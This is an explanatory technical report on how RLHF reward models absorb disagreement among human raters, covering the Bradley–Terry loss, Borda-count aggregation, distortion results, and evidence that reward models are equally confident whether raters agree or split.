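# How Disagreement Between Raters' Values Shows Up Inside Reward Models

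## How reward models learn from raters who disagree

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an AI system's reply and returns a single numerical score, which should predict how much people would like the reply. Developers train reward models on human ratings and then use the scores to train chatbots, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The people who supply the ratings, called raters or annotators, often disagree. Some of this disagreement is error, but raters also have different and lasting standards of what is good, which this report calls value pluralism. A reward model gives each reply a single score, so the scores may average the raters' judgments, preserve their disagreement in some readable form, or favor one side for reasons no rater chose.

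### From ratings to a trained assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides the method into three stages. First, developers take a language model trained to predict the next word in a large body of text and fine-tune it on good replies written by people. Next, they show raters two replies to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model on the answers. Choosing between two replies is much easier than writing an ideal one. Finally, the language model writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring replies. A penalty for moving far from the fine-tuned model limits how much the language model can exploit errors in the scores.

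No rater takes part in that last stage. Whatever the scores have lost of the raters' disagreement, the assistant cannot get back from them.

A reward model is usually built from a language model, here called the base model. Developers replace its output layer with a small new one, the reward head. The network turns the prompt and reply into a long vector, the hidden state (4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model), and the head turns that vector into a single score. The hidden state could therefore, in principle, contain information about disagreement that is missing from the score.

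### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn scores from comparisons, developers need an assumption that links the two. The standard one dates from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If replies A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training then minimises, over all the comparisons in the data, the loss

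$$\ell = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

which shrinks as the chosen reply's score rises above the other's. This is logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. Only differences count: adding 5 to the score of every reply to a prompt changes nothing. The method remains in ordinary use. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), from October 2026, trains its reward models with exactly this loss.

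The formula is usually read as treating a dissenting vote as the result of random noise around one true score for each reply. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe this reading in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. A reply's value to a rater is its true score plus noise, which follows the same distribution for every reply. A rater prefers the lower-scored reply when the noise happens to outweigh the gap between the scores. Users of the model need not believe that people work this way, and *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the formula as a local approximation to a more complex process. But the fitted network can account for a dissenting vote only as noise.

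### Majority labels and all labels

When several people rate the same pair, developers can take a vote and train on the winner (majority labels), or train on every rater's label separately (all labels). Suppose $k$ of $m$ raters prefer A, and write $\Delta$ for the score gap $r_A - r_B$. With all labels the pair contributes

$$-k \log \sigma(\Delta) - (m-k) \log\bigl(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\bigr)$$

The loss divided by $m$ depends on the votes only through the share $k/m$. Training on every vote is therefore the same as training on the vote share (a "soft label"), except that pairs with more raters count more. Using majority labels discards the share before training starts, so a 6–4 vote gives the same label as a 10–0 vote.

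The choice affects how confident the scores are. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained both versions from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on a dataset with four raters per pair. On 500 test pairs, the majority-label model gave the reply it scored higher an average 76% chance of being preferred, compared with 65% for the all-labels model. Held-out accuracy, the share of unseen preferences that a model orders as the rater did, was similar, at 66.3% for majority labels and 64.8% for all labels. Fang and colleagues also found smaller score gaps with soft labels, but their accuracy results were mixed. When trained on the same four-rater dataset, their majority-label model was more accurate than the soft-label model on one benchmark (75.9% against 71.7%) and less accurate on another (57.1% against 59.3%).

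A difference did appear once they trained a language model against the scores with PPO. The run that used the majority-label model soon deteriorated, as measured by a larger reward model used as a stand-in for the truth, and the soft-label run held up better. This result comes from one small language model of a billion parameters, so it is suggestive at most, but it fits the idea that the harm from overconfident scores appears when a model is optimised against them.

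Many datasets don't allow this choice. Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, a common training set, has 169,352 comparisons with one rater per prompt. Its raters may disagree as much as any others, but their disagreement can appear only as conflicting labels on similar pairs.

### Four kinds of disagreement

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels are judgements made under instructions, time pressure and cultural context, and that two reasonable raters may differ. A split vote can have at least four causes.

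Raters may disagree because they hold different values. When a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and one reply offers the comfort of faith and the other a secular reminder that healing takes time, religious and non-religious raters choose differently. Raters may also differ in taste. When a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, some raters like a 356-word answer and others a 53-word one. Sometimes the task is unclear. When a user tells the system to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one reply is a self-description in character and the other is a command prompt, and both are fair readings of the request. Finally, raters make mistakes. When two replies name different algorithms for a number theory problem, a rater who cannot check the mathematics may pick the wrong one.

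The last three examples come from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who sorted real disagreements into underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors. They attributed most of the disagreements to causes other than error. None of their categories is specifically for values. The closest is refusals, which includes disagreements over whether a system should explain how to physically discipline a pet.

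The boundaries between kinds of disagreement are not sharp. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. The answer 1957 refers to the Federation of Malaya, and 1963 to the formation of Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. The question is ambiguous, but which reading comes naturally may depend on where a person is from. Chua and colleagues also let 20 Malaysian participants approve as many replies as they liked, with three people judging three replies to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, two or more replies each won approval from at least two judges. A forced choice between two replies would have made some of that shared approval look like conflict.

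These cases call for different responses. Developers would want other raters' votes to outweigh a mistake, the assistant to ask about an unclear request, and matters of taste to follow the user's preference. Conflicts of value require a decision about whose standard applies, or whether the assistant should take a side at all. The Bradley–Terry loss cannot distinguish these cases because it counts every vote for B the same way, whatever the rater's reason, so equal vote counts produce equal reward gaps.

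The loss also leaves out who voted. *PEBS* (2026) points out that standard training drops the rater's index and so fits an average rater who need not match any actual person. Suppose two pairs of replies each get a 6–4 vote. The pooled counts are the same whether the same four people dissented both times, which suggests a lasting minority, or different people did, which looks more like noise. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) states more generally that once the raters' identities are gone, infinitely many different mixtures of people fit the same vote shares. Researchers use the term "hidden context" for such missing information, which includes anything that affects a rating but does not reach the reward model.

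### Datasets that keep individual ratings

Research on the question needs data in which each rater's label survives. Four datasets carry most of the work.

| Dataset | Raters | Size | Raters on the same pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 227 | 10,461 pairs | 4 |
| HelpSteer2-Disagreements | about 1,000, all in the US | about 12,000 pairs | 3 to 5 |
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 68,371 scored replies | 1 |
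| Community Alignment | 3,603, in five countries | 233,319 comparisons | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts |

In the MultiPref dataset, two people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two ordinary crowdworkers compare each pair of replies. Raters call one reply clearly or slightly better, or declare a tie, which they do about 26% of the time (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025, *ResponseRank*). The dataset first appeared with only combined labels, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues released the individual ones. They also defined a diverging pair as one where raters disagree about which reply is better, excluding cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

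MultiPref can show raters disagreeing about the same pair. Each rater also supplied about 180 labels on average, enough to compare one person's choices across pairs. Four votes per pair are a coarse measure, though. If 60% of a population prefers A, four raters drawn at random will be unanimous about 16% of the time, and a majority of them will prefer B about 18% of the time. Kaufmann and colleagues list the time each rating took and separate judgments of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, but no profile of the raters' beliefs.

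In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), raters instead score each reply on a five-point scale, and researchers infer a preference from the difference between two replies' scores. The team started with three raters per reply and added two more when the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. For the standard release, they kept the three ratings most in agreement, dropped samples that still showed wide gaps, and removed raters who consistently disagreed with the others. These steps removed about half of all ratings. The team acknowledged that some of the differences could reflect individual preference rather than misunderstanding.

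Zhang, Wang and colleagues use HelpSteer2-Disagreements, the version that restores high-disagreement samples. It also contains several people's judgments of the same pair. But any two raters seldom share many items, so it is a poor source for learning whether the same people repeatedly agree with each other. The raters are all American, so it can't be used to study differences between countries.

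PRISM has the most detailed information about its raters. Each participant filled in a survey on their background and values and wrote a short statement of how an AI should behave (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Participants then had conversations with 21 language models, some about topics they thought important or controversial, and scored the replies on a slider from 1 to 100. Researchers can convert these scores into standard comparisons between two replies. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) gets about 57,900 pairs this way.

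Everyone in PRISM wrote their own prompts, so no two people rated the same pair of replies. The dataset can show that people with different profiles prefer different sorts of reply, but not whether they would disagree about the same pair. Two raters may differ only because they asked different questions. The sample also leans White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

Community Alignment covers the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and comes closest to offering both things at once. According to Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the median rater made 67 comparisons, and 44% of the comparisons come with a written explanation. The overlap between raters is confined to prompts that the researchers set in advance. From the second turn of a conversation on, each rater wrote their own. (The figure of 15,000 people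 sometimes attached to this dataset belongs to a separate opinion survey in the same paper.)

That survey also revealed a problem that adding raters would not fix. Participants chose among replies selected to express different values, and their choices varied widely within every country. By default, language models produce a much narrower range of replies. On everyday prompts, only 15% of sets of four sampled replies included at least one that leaned towards traditional values. Raters cannot choose a reply they never see, so a dataset of ordinary model replies may understate how much their values conflict. For Community Alignment, the researchers asked a model to write several contrasting replies together, a method that raised the figure to 60% in their tests.

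### Six raters against four

Suppose ten people compare two replies. Six prefer A and four prefer B. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to this pair alone, with all labels, minimises

$$L(\Delta) = -6 \log \sigma(\Delta) - 4 \log\bigl(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\bigr)$$

The derivative is $10\,\sigma(\Delta) - 6$, which is zero when $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.6$. Solving for the gap gives

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

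A model that averages across raters would score A 0.41 higher and give a 60% chance that any given rater prefers A. The disagreement would appear only as a small gap between the scores.

A model that strongly favours one response would output a large reward gap. A gap of 3, for example, gives A a 95% chance of being preferred, as if nearly all raters agreed, and a gap of −3 does the same for B. A single majority label for A pushes the model towards a large positive gap, because the loss on that label keeps falling however large the gap gets. The gap stops growing only when other training pairs limit it or training ends.

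A model that represents the split needs more than one score per reply. It could hold two reward functions, one with weight 0.6 that scores A 3 points above B and one with weight 0.4 that scores B 3 points above A. Halpern and colleagues define an exact criterion for this, called pairwise calibration. For every pair of replies A and B, the total weight of the reward functions that score A higher should equal the share of raters who prefer A.

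Held-out accuracy cannot distinguish these three, because any model that ranks A first agrees with six of the ten raters, whether its reward gap is 0.41 or 3. Comparing predicted probabilities with vote shares does reveal the model that picks a side, since it predicts 95% when only 60% of raters prefer A. With ten raters, the vote share on one pair has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the comparison has to pool many pairs.

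A model that averages raters' values and a model that represents the split with two functions both predict about a 60% chance that a randomly picked rater chooses A. Their predictions differ once a rater's earlier choice is known. If someone who chose B is shown a second pair with the same conflict, the averaging model still predicts a 40% chance of B, while the two-function model predicts about 89%, because that person very probably belongs to the minority. Distinguishing the two models therefore requires data that follow the same raters across several pairs.

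An averaging reward model does not guarantee an even-handed assistant, either. Suppose the language model starts out equally likely to write A or B, and training maximises the score minus $\tau$ times the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point. The odds of A over B at the optimum are $e^{\Delta/\tau}$, or $1.5^{1/\tau}$ here. The assistant writes A 60% of the time with $\tau = 1$, but about 98% of the time with $\tau = 0.1$, when its behaviour barely reflects the four raters' preference.

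The gap of 0.41 holds for a pair fitted in isolation. A real reward model uses the same weights to score every pair, so its gap on this pair also depends on thousands of other comparisons and on what the base model had already learned.

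## The view that training combines raters by an implicit vote

With two replies, a reward model can match the raters' vote exactly. With three or more, one score per reply usually cannot match every vote at once, so training sacrifices accuracy on some pairs. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, under idealised conditions, Bradley–Terry training ranks replies by a voting rule called Borda count. If the result carries over to real reward models, developers who pool comparisons from raters with different values are combining them by Borda count, even though nobody chose that rule.

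### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues write the value of reply $a$ as $u(a,z)$, where $z$ is the hidden context, the information that a reward model lacks. The rater's identity matters most here, but $z$ also includes the instructions the rater was following, facts that only the rater could see, and lapses of judgment. Hidden context therefore includes both random error and conflicts of values.

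The training data show only how often one reply beats another when all the contexts are mixed together:

$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z\bigl[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\bigr]$$

Ties count as half a win. A rater who barely prefers $a$ adds as much to this share as one who strongly prefers it.

### Why the scores follow Borda count

A reply's Borda count is its average share of wins against the other replies. With $n$ replies,

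$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The theorem assumes that the data are unlimited, so the vote shares are exact; that raters compare every pair equally often; and that the model can give each reply any score, independently of the others.

At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each reply's score $r_a$ is zero. This gives

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

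The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for reply $a$ against the others, and the right side is the number it actually has. Adding a half to both sides, for $a$ tying with itself, turns the left side into $f(r_a)$, where $f(r) = \sum_b \sigma(r - r_b)$ is the same increasing function for every reply. A reply with more wins must therefore have a higher score. Training makes each reply's predicted total match its actual total, but the predictions for individual pairs may still be wrong.

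Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan and colleagues interpreted it in terms of hidden context and added a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a unique solution. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the proof without that penalty.

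Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that the Borda count of a reply $a$ is an average percentile. It is the share of replies that a rater likes less than $a$, averaged over raters. The count uses only the ranking implied by each rater's utilities, so the strength of a preference between two replies matters only to the extent that other replies rank between them.

### Majorities with little at stake

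Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users value grant information at 0 and other content at 1, while the other 20% value grant information at 10 and other content at 0.

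The average utility of the grant information is $0.2 \times 10 = 2$, and that of the other content is $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$. But the other content gets 80% of the votes, so the trained reward model scores it higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. The score gap would be the same if the grant information were worth 1,000 to the low-income students.

Noise in the votes helps only a little. If each user chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model of their own utilities, people with little at stake often pick the reply they like less. High-income users then choose the other content 73% of the time and low-income users almost never do, so the other content still wins with 58% of the vote. Once someone is nearly certain to choose the grant information, a stronger preference adds almost nothing to its share of the vote.

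Siththaranjan and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the vote to rank replies the same way as average utility. It concerns the remainders left after subtracting a reply's average utility from each rater's utility for it. The two rankings match if the remainders follow the same distribution for every reply, are independent across replies, and are reasonably well behaved around zero. This condition describes random error fairly well but conflicting values poorly, because some replies divide people and others don't. In the grant example, the remainders are −2 and +8 for the grant information, but only +0.2 and −0.8 for the other content.

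A better algorithm would not remove the problem, as they show with two example populations. In both, everyone values reply A at 0. In the first, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, so B is better on average. In the second, the values are 1 and −3, so B is worse on average. Both populations split 50–50 on every comparison, so no algorithm can distinguish them from comparison data, however much it has.

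Different data might recover the average of raters' utilities. If raters reported their utilities directly, fitting them by least squares would recover the average, provided that a 10 meant the same for every rater. Linking several judgments to the same rater also helps. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of at least three replies. The survey by Halpern and colleagues reports that two comparisons from each rater can be enough under mild structural conditions.

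### A winner that loses to another reply

Borda count gives the same result as majority rule when there are only two options, but the results can differ when there is a third. Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. Reply X beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so its Borda count is 0.6. Reply Y loses to X but beats Z unanimously, so its Borda count is $(0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7$. Z gets 0.2. Training therefore puts Y first, although most raters prefer X to Y.

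Solving the equations puts Y's score about 0.31 above X's, and X's about 1.24 above Z's. The fitted model then predicts these votes:

| Comparison | Actual share for the first reply | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 60% | 42% |
| X against Z | 60% | 78% |
| Y against Z | 100% | 82% |

Each reply's total is right (X has 1.2 wins in both columns), but every individual prediction is off by about 18 points. This error would remain even with unlimited data.

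The winner may not have the highest average utility either. If the larger group values X at 10, Y at 1 and Z at 0, and the smaller group values Y at 2, Z at 1 and X at 0, the averages are 6 for X and 1.4 for Y. Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed a similar case to show that training can go wrong even when the majority agrees with average utility. In their example, the majority's preference matches the ranking by average utility on all three pairs, but training still reverses one of them.

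Training on majority labels would change the outcome. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that it produces the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many rivals they beat. X beats two, so X comes first. Replacing raters' individual labels with the majority label may look like data cleaning, but it also means choosing a voting rule.

The choice of which pairs to show raters also affects the ranking. In the example, if raters compare X with Y exactly twice as often as each of the other pairs, X and Y tie. If they compare X with Y even more often, X leads, though no rater's preferences have changed, because the direct comparisons between X and Y now carry more weight in the loss than Y's easy wins over Z.

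Near-duplicates have a similar effect. Suppose the pool of replies contains X, Z and four paraphrases of Y, and raters split evenly between the paraphrases. X still has a Borda count of 0.6, but each version of Y now scores $(0.4 + 3 \times 0.5 + 1)/5 = 0.58$, so adding paraphrases of Y has put it behind X. This is a realistic worry because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes a fix by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives crowded regions of similar replies less weight in the loss, though someone must decide how to measure similarity.

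### Reasons to misreport

Voting theorists have long known that Borda count can reward dishonesty, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward models have the same problem. In the example with X, Y and Z, the larger group can get its favourite by pretending to dislike Y. If all of its members rank the replies X, Z, Y, then Y's Borda count falls from 0.7 to 0.4 and X wins with 0.6. X still wins if only some of the group lie, as long as they make up more than a third of it.

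The smaller group can respond. X is its last choice, so it would gain by pretending to prefer Z to Y. Every rater would then report preferring Z to Y, and Z would win with 0.7. But everyone actually prefers Y to Z, so two rounds of sensible tactics would produce a result that every rater likes less than the result of honest answers.

This requires raters who can guess how others will vote and who care about the trained model. A crowdworker paid by the comparison probably has neither the knowledge nor the motive. Users whose feedback shapes a product they rely on have more reason to exaggerate, and an organised campaign would also have the means. Siththaranjan and colleagues derive the incentive from voting theory, but their experiments do not test whether raters act on it.

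### Whether Borda count is a fair compromise

Reply Y is a defensible choice because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of raters rank X last. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that Borda count favours broadly acceptable replies over those backed by a narrower majority, and penalises polarising ones. Developers may want this for an assistant that must give everybody the same answer. Ignoring the intensity of preferences also has an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a system that maximises average utility could cater to whoever holds the most extreme preferences.

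The same survey gives the standard counterargument, that Borda count tends to favour bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. The paraphrase example suggests another problem, because whether Y counts as the compromise depends on how often Z and the copies of Y appear in the sample, which has nothing to do with what raters want. When there are only two replies, as in the grant example, there is no middle option to choose.

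*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proposes instead using a maximal lottery, a random mixture of replies that no other mixture beats in an average head-to-head vote. When majority preferences form a cycle, the lottery spreads probability over several replies. When one reply beats every other, the lottery always chooses it, so in the example it would always choose X, the last choice of 40% of raters. Replacing Borda count with this rule to protect minorities would therefore not help in such a case.

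Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the rules by how much average utility they can lose. They place utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(a) - u(b)))$, so a larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by what the trained assistant achieves, in the worst case. When each rater supplies one comparison and there are many possible replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

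$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

Maximal lotteries attain this bound. Borda count does worse, but its distortion is at most the square of the bound. At $\beta = 5$, where a rater has a more than 99% chance of picking a reply worth 1 over one worth 0, the bound is about 2.5 and its square is about 6.4. Much of the potential loss therefore comes from relying on comparisons at all.

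Those figures leave out the penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting model. With the penalty, Gölz and colleagues found that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in $\beta$. Their example has three replies, A, B and C. Most raters value C at 1, A slightly and B not at all, while a tiny minority values only B. Nearly all the sampled comparisons involve C. A and B both usually lose to it, but the minority's votes give B slightly more wins, so B scores above A despite a far lower average utility. This does no harm if the assistant can produce C. But if the starting model almost never produces C and the penalty keeps it that way, the assistant is left with A and B, and it produces B.

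In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues responded that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the replies raters compared and the replies the starting model writes. They proved that when the two distributions match, a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. A moderate mismatch leads to a moderate loss. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, and their results are compatible. Together, the results suggest that developers should collect comparisons on their own model's replies. A dataset such as PRISM, which mixes replies from many models, offers less protection against this loss.

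Low distortion protects average utility, but a minority can still fare badly. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues raised this concern in 2024 when they proposed MaxMin-RLHF, arguing that a single reward cannot represent groups with conflicting preferences. Gölz and colleagues summarise the worry as RLHF following a majority group and ignoring a minority. The argument is hard to dispute, since any single score for the grant information must put one group's preferred reply second. But the same is true of every rule that outputs one ranking, including a rule that maximises average utility. The argument is therefore a reason to use more than one reward function, as Chakraborty and colleagues do, but it does not show that Borda count is worse than other rules for setting a single one.

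### Networks that share parameters

The Borda theorem assumes that each reply's score can be set independently, whereas a real reward model scores all replies with the same weights. Sharing weights lets the model apply what it learns from one prompt to others, which is necessary when most prompts have only one vote.

A weaker version of the theorem survives. Write $\phi$ for the hidden state of a reply. In the form that Liu and colleagues describe, the reward head's score is a weighted sum of its entries. At the optimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights is zero:

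$$\sum_i \bigl(1 - \sigma(\Delta_i)\bigr)\bigl(\phi(\text{chosen}_i) - \phi(\text{rejected}_i)\bigr) = 0$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the score gap between the chosen and the rejected reply in comparison $i$. If $\phi$ had a separate entry for each reply, this would be the earlier equation about wins. In a real network the entries are features that many replies share, so training balances predicted against actual wins feature by feature, across all prompts. A minority's view on one subject can be outweighed by votes on quite different subjects that happen to involve the same features.

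Sharing weights across replies can break guarantees that Borda count provides. When each reply's score can be set independently, a reply that every rater prefers to another always scores higher. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that this can fail when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, even if every rater supplies a complete ranking. Their result covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide family of similar losses.

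A small example based on their construction shows how. Each reply has two features. For 60% of raters the features have weights 1 and 4, and for the other 40% they have weights −1 and 0. Three replies, with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), account for the large disagreements. Fitting a model to the raters' votes gives weights of about 0.27 and 0, so the model ignores the second feature. Each reply is then given a near-twin, and the twin of (0, 0) has features (−0.01, 0.005). Both groups value this twin at 0.01 and the original at 0, so everyone prefers the twin. The other two twins differ from their originals by only 0.01, in the first feature, and barely change the fitted weights. The model therefore scores the twin of (0, 0) about 0.003 below the original, although every rater prefers the twin.

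Ge and colleagues also proved that such models can fail to produce the majority's ranking even when the majority's preferences are consistent and the features allow that ranking. Training on majority labels fixes this failure but not the first. They designed a rule based on Copeland's that satisfies both requirements. They stressed that their results are theoretical and that they were not trying to outperform existing methods.

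A developer has some reasons to worry less about this failure. The reversed pair above is nearly a tie, large groups of raters are seldom unanimous, and standard training adjusts the whole network, so the features are not fixed. On the other hand, Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy extended the failure beyond weighted sums in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026). They argue that unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a handful of written principles, each used to judge which reply follows it better, because so few judgments can easily agree. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines the practical trade-offs of imposing the two requirements anyway.

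Few studies have tested the Borda theorem directly on trained models. Siththaranjan and colleagues did so with artificial data, where each option was a number between 0 and 1. Everyone valued options below 0.8 at the number itself. Half the population valued options above 0.8 at twice the number, and the other half valued them at zero. Average utility keeps rising past 0.8, but the Borda count drops sharply there because half the people rank those options at the bottom. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

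Their experiment with a language model is less conclusive. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward models on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, in which some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. The test used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, each with one safe and one harmful reply. A model trained only on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful reply 52.4% of the time, one trained only on harmlessness labels 3.7%, and one trained on both 25.1%. The mixture clearly produced a compromise, but many rules other than Borda count would give a figure somewhere in between. (The same paper uses these data to test reward models that output a range of scores.)

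With the original labels, the model could infer from the prompt which standard applied, because most of the harmlessness prompts were written to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers had to relabel half the data with GPT-3.5 to hide the context. Prompts may reveal raters' values in the same way wherever people write their own, as in PRISM. A network could then learn to favour religious replies to religious-sounding prompts, averaging only over the people who write such prompts.

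The theorem also concerns only the order of the scores, while a reinforcement learning algorithm responds to the size of the gaps between them. The evidence on gaps fits poorly with a faithful count of votes, because Zhang and colleagues found that reward models give similar gaps to pairs where raters diverge and pairs where they agree, even after training on all labels.

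## The view that reward models side with one group of raters

Reward models give similar score gaps whether raters are split or unanimous. Zhang and colleagues argue that an assistant trained on these scores therefore learns to write for a single perspective. If the gaps followed the vote, they would be smaller when raters were split, and the scores would reflect some of the disagreement. The scores might match the same raters' preferences each time, or the model might favor one response in each pair for unrelated reasons. There is fairly good evidence that reward models favor one response even when raters disagree, but much less about whose preferences that response reflects.

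### Equally confident when raters split

To compare the gaps in their majority-label and all-labels models, Zhang and colleagues sorted the MultiPref test pairs by how the four raters had voted. They counted a pair as an agreed preference if no rater chose the reply that the majority rejected, and as an agreed tie if most raters called it a tie. Diverging pairs make up 39% of the dataset. For each kind of pair, they averaged the probability that the model gave to the reply it scored higher, so 50% would mean no preference.

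| Raters' votes | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 78.6% | 66.9% |
| Diverging | 79.8% | 66.3% |
| Agreed tie | 66% | 58% |

When trained on majority labels, the model was slightly more confident on pairs that divided raters than on pairs where they agreed. Training on all labels lowered its confidence on both kinds of pair by about the same amount.

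The team also tested whether a small gap could serve as a warning that raters would disagree. For the single-score models they trained, on MultiPref and on HelpSteer2, the AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Two much larger public reward models did no better on MultiPref: Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model reached 0.49 and Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron 0.40. (Agreed ties also have small gaps, which may be why the figures fall below 0.5.)

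The result was milder when the team trained models to predict HelpSteer2's five-point ratings directly. With combined labels, the average gap fell from 1.57 points on agreed preferences to 1.22 on diverging pairs, but the AUROC was still only 0.49.

### Why training on every label should have helped

The all-labels result is puzzling because the trained model gave about 66% whether or not the raters agreed. A model that matched the votes exactly would give the majority's choice 75% on a 3–1 split, each reply 50% on a 2–2 split, and the chosen reply close to 100% when all four raters agreed.

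The all-labels model's confidence was about right on average, though, since it matched how often the model agreed with individual labels, whereas the majority-label model was overconfident by about ten points. So training on all labels seems to have removed the overconfidence without teaching the model to predict which pairs would divide people. "Siding with one group" therefore fairly describes the majority-label model's scores on diverging pairs, but is rather strong for the all-labels model's.

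The distinction matters less once the assistant is trained to score highly. A probability of 66.3% corresponds to a gap of about 0.68 between the two replies' scores. With a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model ($\tau = 0.1$, as in the example of six raters against four), that gap gives the favoured reply odds of roughly 900 to 1. The assistant would favour one reply just as strongly on a pair where half the raters object as on a pair where nobody does.

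### Possible explanations

Four votes measure a population's opinion only roughly, so some of the "agreed" pairs would have divided a larger panel. This blurs the comparison but seems unlikely to erase the difference between agreed and divided pairs. Suppose that half of all pairs divide the population 50–50, the other half divide it 90–10, and nobody declares a tie. Four raters will then be unanimous on 12.5% of the evenly divided pairs and about 66% of the others. A model that predicted the population's true shares would give the more popular reply an average of 84% on unanimous pairs and 61% on the rest. In the experiment, the difference was about one point, and with majority labels it was reversed.

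The training data may also contain too few ratings per pair. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) blame the usual practice of collecting one either-or label per pair, which hides how much other people would have disagreed about the choice. They tested a popular public reward model, built on the small language model DeBERTa, on 150 pairs of replies from six datasets. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each reply, and the researchers averaged the estimates. The model's predictions correlated with these averages at 0.80 on the 44 pairs whose prompt had a single correct answer, and at 0.57 on the 106 pairs whose prompt allowed several good answers.

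A lower correlation can be a statistical artefact, because estimates that cluster around five out of ten leave little variation to predict. But the average error was also larger, at 26 percentage points compared with 16. The main weakness is that three people guessed how others would vote, and nobody counted actual votes.

Padmakumar and colleagues then tried to repair the model without collecting new ratings. They asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to judge each training pair ten times and turned the results into a margin $m$, equal to 1 if all ten judgments agreed and 0 if they split five to five. The new loss is

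$$\ell = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

With $m = 1$, the chosen reply must lead by one extra point to reach the same loss as before, while with $m = 0$ the loss is unchanged. The method therefore pushes replies further apart on clear-cut pairs, which leaves contested pairs with relatively smaller gaps. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several good answers and stayed at 0.80 on the others. This is a modest gain on a small test set. Ten samples from one language model may also reflect that model's uncertainty more than real disagreement among people, and Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for using language models in this way is mixed.

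Sparse labels probably explain some of the overconfidence in ordinary reward models, but they can't explain the whole finding, because the all-labels models had four votes on every MultiPref pair. The data also contain information about disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model to output a range of scores, it detected diverging pairs better than chance.

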